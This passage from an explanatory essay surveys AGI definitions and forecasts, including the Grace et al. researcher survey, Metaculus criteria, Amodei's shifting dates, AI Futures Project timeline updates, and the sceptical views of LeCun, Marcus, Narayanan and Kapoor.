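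Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, does not accept that Astra is AGI, for the more principled reason that the term has no definition stable enough to test the claim against. In her view, better benchmarks would not solve this, because each measures something specific and people would still disagree about whether that is general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, also objects more to their question than to their answer, and criticizes them for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

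Despite titling their essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that general intelligence needs "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". They still see a real difference between programs built for one job and models that can attempt almost anything. One can accept that difference without agreeing that these models should be called AGI.

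Bauschard settles on "proto-AGI" for Astra, but he doesn't think schools should wait for a better answer. A system that can do most homework has already changed what homework can show about a student, even if it can't do everything else people can.

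## Forecasts by those who say not yet

Most people who deny that powerful AI exists still expect it at some point, and their dates range from next year to the next century. The dates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that "timelines" can refer to, including AI taking over AI research, a visible effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

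### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

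These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation too. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but they suggest some possible reasons. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. The 2016 version of the survey also had a large gap. Its forecast for tasks was 2061, then 45 years away, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation of labour 122 years away.

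The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers averaging 17 years away. Answers from those asked for the probability for fixed years implied 34 years.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because some of its forecasts have failed badly. The researchers expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's internal model produced a proof for one of these, Navier–Stokes, after about three years. The other dates aren't necessarily wrong by the same factor. For example, the researchers expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house, and progress in mathematics is little evidence of how soon that will happen.

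### A model car

Forecasting sites need criteria that a stranger could apply years later. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its criteria require a single unified system that can do four things:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose a machine.
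2. Assemble a complicated model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware.
3. Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

"Unified" means that the system can, for instance, explain its exam answers or report its progress on the car. The exam and the programming problems are probably easy for the best models of late 2026, so the date depends mostly on the conversation and the car. A system could meet Carlsmith's definition by being superhuman at hacking and planning, even if it couldn't assemble the car.

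Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot. In October 2025, Metaculus users forecast the weaker version for August 2027 and the full one for October 2033, so the choice of criteria changed the forecast by about six years.

In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the full version in April 2030, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between 2026 and 2038. Their estimate later moved to 2033, but by late 2026 it had returned to 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

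### One or two years away since 2024

Amodei expects more computing power and more training tasks to produce powerful AI without any new idea, because they have so far made AI predictably better at nearly every measurable mental skill. He first gave a date in October 2024, which The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In June 2026 he repeated the scaling argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) and asked for much stricter regulation.

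| When | Forecast for powerful AI |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | As early as 2026, but possibly much later |
| March 2025 (Anthropic's advice to the US government) | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Perhaps only one to two years away, or considerably longer |
| June 2026 | Likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two |

In his November essay, he calls this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and argues for slowing down. Over 20 months, the earliest date has moved from 2026 to about mid-2027, so it has stayed roughly a year ahead. Most of these statements are too hedged to be proved wrong, since "possibly much later" allows for any later date.

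The March 2025 forecast is firmer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from late 2025, proposed a way to test it. Under that test, powerful AI should be able to automate AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction has failed if AI systems are obviously incapable of this at the start of July 2027.

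Redwood Research also worked backwards from March 2027 to identify the milestones AI should reach before then. By September 2026, AI should have been making research engineers about five times faster and usually completing engineering tasks that take people many months. By December, it should be able to do virtually all research engineering. Progress is well behind this schedule. In METR's November results, the best models reached tasks that take people about a working week, and in September OpenAI's staff were still stepping in on many much shorter tasks.

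Redwood Research, which gave Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance, underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. It expected a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026.

Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 and essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true on time. Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, so AI's share had grown as he predicted, but more slowly.

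### A model surprised by its own subject

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates much more than Amodei has. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists the median dates that Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything: 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 by November. The group's forecasts then moved earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automating all of an AI company's coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

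Part of the difficulty was that the method relied on METR's time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to a fully automated coder, and people disagree about whether horizons will keep growing exponentially or faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing the growth assumption alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 adjustable parameters instead of 33.

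In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coders. It subtracts one from the speedup, estimates how quickly the result doubles, and extends the trend. For example, if coders are twice as fast now and full automation corresponds to a speedup of 20, the number has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That would take a little over two years if the number doubles every six months, or 17 months if it doubles every four.

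METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They kept only the simulations that matched it, and in the median simulation, an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff arrived in February 2027. The predicted date was later when they also required the simulations to match a much smaller speedup in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

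All the forecasters now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

Filtering the simulations is reasonable if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome occurred. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations may not be a good guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. They also rely heavily on one measurement, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz agrees with the move towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

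On this view, the main ability AI still lacks is research taste. If AI has not taken over research by the end of 2027, and there has been no slowdown, the forecast was wrong. A slowdown would make a missed forecast much harder to interpret.

The group's record so far is mixed. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace across metrics that included data centres and benchmark scores. They later raised that figure to 75%. They estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point, but by November they thought this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. A swing this large in nine months probably reflects the difficulty of measuring the boost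 as well as real progress.

### New ideas first

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But others may expect equally high scores and still give later dates because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level ability. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus hold a similar position.

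LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta to found his own company, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system plan and predict the results of its actions. He also thinks they lack lasting memory. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed training systems to predict in abstract terms what will happen, rather than word by word or pixel by pixel.

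He has also made a mathematical argument against language models. If each token has an independent chance *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. GPT-5 used at least 100,000 tokens on typical software tasks that take a person an hour. Even if only one token in 10,000 ruined the answer, it would complete about one such task in 22,000. METR's curve gives it about a two-thirds chance of completing a task of that length. The argument fails because models correct many of their mistakes.

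Another of LeCun's predictions failed sooner. In an interview in January 2022, he said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is also evidence against his broader claim, since a player must work out what each action does. But those games have fixed rules and small grids, and LeCun is mostly concerned with the physical world, where a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. If a robot built on a language model learned an unfamiliar household job that quickly, it would be strong evidence against his claim.

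Marcus emphasises reliable reasoning and wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as he argued in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If the title is a forecast, AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 have refuted it. His complaint about reliability has held up better, because the tasks that the best models can complete 50% of the time are still much longer than those they can complete 80% of the time.

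His ten-task bet with Miles Brundage is a clear test, and in September he credited Astra with only one or two of the tasks. One of the ten is to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and another is to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra has done something close to both, but the games it played were ARC's, which are simpler than commercial ones, and formalising one famous proof doesn't show that it could formalise arbitrary proofs.

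Marcus's defenders can fairly say that the best systems are already partly the hybrids he asked for, since proof checkers and code interpreters are symbolic tools. However, the models learned to write the symbolic programs themselves, without the fundamental redesign he thought necessary.

### Decades of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because adoption is slow, rather than because AI lacks one particular ability. A large rise in productivity across many industries within a few years would be evidence against this forecast, and so would hospitals or banks handing important decisions to AI without long trials.

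So far, the evidence from outside AI companies mostly fits their view. Software releases on GitHub have grown far less than the amount of code, and the best agents still fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic fits their view less well, since Claude took over most of the company's coding in little over a year. But a software company can easily test code and undo mistakes, so its pace may be a poor guide to how quickly a hospital would change.

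In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third *AI 2027* author. They all expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon, and thought AI might still fail at mundane tasks. Both have happened in 2026, with near-perfect scores on FrontierMath and failures at routine office work. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on strong AGI not arriving in the next few years.
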